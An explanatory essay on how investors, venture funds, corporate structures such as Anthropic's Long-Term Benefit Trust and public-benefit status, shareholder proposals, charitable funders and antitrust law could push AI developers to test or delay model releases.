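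Many investors negotiate rights to information and vetoes over certain decisions, but these mostly protect their money. Before Anthropic listed, its preferred shareholders elected one director. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that if this director didn't approve certain issues of new stock, existing investors got some protection against dilution of their stakes. An investor could ask for a similar right over the release of a model that had failed a safety test, but might not use it, since blocking the release would cost both the developer and the investor money.

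Information rights are riskier when the investor is also a competitor. Google invests in Anthropic but also sells competing models, so detailed reports on Anthropic's unreleased models could help Google compete. A Federal Trade Commission staff report in January 2025 raised a similar concern about cloud companies' access to sensitive information from their AI partners. The risk would be smaller if test results went to an independent expert who told investors only whether the model passed.

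### In the fund

A fund with a longer term makes it easier for the companies it invests in to wait. Breakthrough Energy Ventures, which backs climate technology, has a 20-year term, and Sequoia Capital moved to an evergreen structure in 2021. Barrot's evidence suggests that evergreen funds behave differently, but it doesn't cover safety. Such a fund might also tolerate a badly run company for longer, and its limited partners would pay fees for more years. At 2 percent a year on $100 million, fees come to $20 million over ten years and $40 million over twenty, if the rate never falls.

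Fund managers could instead receive part of their pay later. Suppose a fund buys shares for $10 million and sells them for $50 million, which earns its managers $8 million. The limited partners hold back $2 million of this for three years and keep it if a serious fault from before the sale is discovered in that time. A $500,000 test would remove a 10 percent chance of such a fault but wouldn't raise the sale price. The test reduces the managers' share of the profit by $100,000 but saves them $200,000 on average, so they should want it. Without the holdback, the test would only reduce their pay.

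Since 2015, the UK has similarly required large banks to be able to reclaim senior staff's bonuses years later if misconduct emerges. No venture fund seems to have tied its managers' pay to product safety this way. Fund managers might press a company to keep a fault quiet until the three years were up, much as chief executives with more shares seem to delay recalls. An independent reviewer would have to decide when the fault began, and the managers should lose less if the company reported it promptly.

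### In the company

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to consider more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) lists three interests that its directors must balance: the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

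This makes it harder for shareholders to sue directors who delay a model for safety, but it does much less to make directors delay one. Delaware law gives directors wide discretion over how to strike the balance, and only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue them for getting it wrong. A listing makes it easier for shareholders to sue. In a private company, they need 2 percent of the shares between them, which would be about $30 billion at Anthropic's listing value. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. But shareholders will probably rarely sue to make a company less profitable.

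ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) names the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade among the few listed companies of this kind. None is close to Anthropic's size, so we can learn little from them about what happens when caution costs billions. Companies can also give up the status. Musk's xAI started as a benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped the status by May 2024, according to CNBC.

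Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) suggested that the status might lead some investors to pay less for Anthropic's shares. The company sold them above its planned price range, so any discount was too small to spoil the sale.

Anthropic added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose most of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which a special class of shares let the trustees elect more directors over time. The table compares the arrangements just before and after the November 2026 listing, based on accounts by loops and Zinner.

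| Board seats | Who filled them before the listing | Who fills them now |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The Trust | The Trust |
| 2 | Holders of common shares | A general shareholder vote, in which the founders have 50.1 percent |
| 1 | Investors with voting preferred shares | The same general vote |

The listing took away the only seat that outside investors could fill by themselves. They now share 49.9 percent of the general vote with everyone who buys the stock. If Amazon or Google sells its non-voting shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares gain votes, but only within that 49.9 percent. The founders can't lose their majority through new share sales either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that their special share lapses only if the number of the seven founders in the company that holds it stays below three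 for 90 days. If a majority of them can't agree, the share follows the public's votes.

The Trust has no expiry date, but its majority of four out of seven board seats is less secure than it sounds. Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates the first board majority of Trust appointees to April 14, 2026. One of those appointees resigned in May, which left three among six directors. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive usually broke ties. It was up to the trustees to fill the seat, but it was still empty in late October, so the Trust's appointees couldn't outvote the other directors during most of the preparations for the listing.

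The board also has a check on the Trust. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch, a board committee can reject the Trust's choice of director for one of the four Trust seats, or its removal of that director without cause, and let employees decide by vote.

Early critics worried most about investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust under terms that Anthropic hadn't published. In the September 2026 charter, loops found no clause letting shareholders override the Trust, and converting the Trust's special share into an ordinary one required its consent. But the separate agreement governing the Trust was still unpublished in early October and could have contained a way to dissolve it. The main threat now comes from the founders and employees, who can overrule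 the Trust if they act together.

The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. In October they were the head of a global health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz calls this a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust has no say over daily management or strategy. It gets advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but to stop an ordinary release it would have to persuade its directors or replace them. That might work in a long dispute over the company's direction, but much less well when a launch is a week away. OpenAI's nonprofit has a committee that can halt a release directly.

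There is no public record of the Trust overruling Anthropic's management, so we don't know how it would fare in a conflict. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a good test, which is whether the power to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) compares the arrangement with OpenAI's board in 2023, which had every formal power it needed and still lost. Anthropic is better protected in one respect, because it kept about $117 billion from the listing and doesn't need investors' approval to cover its near-term costs. But its staff could still leave, and they now own shares that could lose value.

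### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders of a listed company can ask for a vote on a proposal at its annual meeting. Several have done so over AI, usually to demand a report.

| Company and meeting | What the proposal wanted | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | about 21% |
| Apple, February 2024 | Report on its use of AI and ethical guidelines | about 37% |
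| Netflix, June 2024 | Report on its use of AI and ethical guidelines | about 43% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on where its AI training data comes from | about 36% |

All four shareholder proposals failed, and none would have delayed a product even if it had passed. Boards can usually ignore a proposal that passes. But a 43 percent vote is high enough to embarrass a board, and companies sometimes agree to publish information if a proposal is withdrawn.

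The results mean less at a company its founders control. If a founder with 60 percent of the votes opposes a proposal and half of the other votes favor it, the proposal gets only 20 percent of the vote. At Anthropic, a proposal the founders oppose can't get more than 49.9 percent.

US regulators have also made it easier for companies to block shareholder proposals. In February 2025, Securities and Exchange Commission staff widened the grounds on which a company may leave a proposal off the ballot. That November, the staff said they would stop reviewing most such decisions for the coming proxy season, so shareholders who wanted to challenge an exclusion had to consider going to court.

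### Limited partners, governments and charities

Limited partners could ask for any of these terms from the venture funds they finance. The best time to ask is about halfway through a fund's life, when its managers are usually raising the next one. A pension fund could then ask how many companies in the current fund had tested their products on patients or let outsiders test their models. Norway's sovereign fund told companies in 2023 what it expects from their boards on responsible AI, but it mostly owns listed shares. We have no evidence that limited partners have changed how a venture-backed AI company tests its products. The most successful funds also have more willing investors than they need, so they can turn down any who set awkward conditions.

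Public and charitable funders don't need a return, so they can pay for work that no investor would fund, such as long trials of ways to prevent cancer. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, a US charity, shows what a funder with a clear goal can do. It put about $150 million into a drug program at the company that became part of Vertex, which produced the first drug to treat an underlying cause of the disease. In 2014 the charity sold its royalty rights for $3.3 billion. This is one famous success, though, and government grants didn't noticeably help the surgical device ventures.

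AI safety has some funders of this kind. The Cooperative AI Foundation began in 2021 with $15 million for research on how AI systems interact. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on this subject from three leading developers. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which is roughly equal to Anthropic's minimum computing payments to Google and Amazon over six or seven hours.

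Much larger sums may be on the way. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares into its own Public Benefit Fund and that each founder has promised to give away 80 percent of their stake. At the listing price, the fund's shares were worth about $70 billion and the founders' pledges about $110 billion. Only some of this may go to safety work, since benefiting humanity covers a lot besides safety. Donors whose wealth is in Anthropic shares would lose money if they paid for research that led a regulator to hold back Anthropic's models. They could reduce that conflict by selling the shares first and letting someone else choose the projects.

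### Will a careful fund lose the deal?

A founder who can choose her investors may avoid one who insists on longer testing. Suppose two funds each offer a company $10 million. One wants 25 percent of the shares and an immediate launch. The other insists on an extra year of testing and makes up for it by accepting 20 percent. The company sells for $160 million either way.

| | Quick fund | Careful fund |
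|---|---|---|
| Sale | After 5 years | After 6 years |
| Founders receive | $120 million | $128 million |
| Fund receives | $40 million | $32 million |
| Fund's yearly return | 32% | 21% |

Some founders would wait a year for another $8 million. But the careful fund's limited partners give up 11 percentage points of return a year, and most of them would eventually take their money elsewhere. So the objection is strong unless a buyer would pay more because of the results or the founders wanted the trial anyway.

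A fund with a good reputation has more room to insist on safety terms. Hsu (2004), in *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?*, studied start-ups that had received several offers. Founders were about three times as likely to accept an offer from a highly reputed investor, and sold such investors their shares at a discount of 10 to 14 percent. A leading fund could give up some of that discount in exchange for a safety milestone and probably still win the deal.

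None of this helps much at the largest developers. An investor who owns 0.01 percent of OpenAI can't demand anything, because OpenAI could easily replace the money. Investors had much more influence over these companies when they were small. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who also funds research on AI risk, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. An investor who wanted a validation milestone in a frontier developer's contract would have had to ask for it at that early stage.

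### Can investors agree on safety together?

If every fund demanded the same tests, no founder could escape them by choosing another fund. But competitors who agree to limit what they offer may break antitrust law, and good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

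AI developers already face such a claim. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs argue that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions worth less, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

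The plaintiffs say the companies largely formed the agreement on September 12, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with it. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described the pressure not to slow down alone. That statement asked for government support, which is very different from making a private deal. The plaintiffs will need more than this, because US courts require evidence of an actual agreement, and executives may share an opinion without having made one.

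The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own. They also don't object to developers asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). So even in their view, Anthropic's six-week delay and a campaign for compulsory tests would both be legal.

The suit doesn't name any investors, but in a separate case in November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shares in competing coal companies to reduce coal production. In August 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed. Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft each own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would have reason to worry about a similar suit if they asked both companies to delay their models.

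Amodei wanted the government to grant a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety with each other without legal risk. Sam Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. *AI & Antitrust*, published in November 2026 by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, includes antitrust experts' views on this. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A safety exemption could also protect companies that hold back a product for other reasons, such as keeping prices high. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, though an answer can take months.

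Funds can reduce the risk by sharing contract language without agreeing to use it. The National Venture Capital Association already publishes model documents that many US funds adapt for their deals. It could add an optional validation milestone and leave each fund to decide whether to include it. Agreeing to refuse money to any company that rejected the clause would be much riskier, because it would look like a boycott. With an optional clause, founders could still go to less careful funds, but careful funds wouldn't have to draft and defend an unfamiliar demand in every deal.
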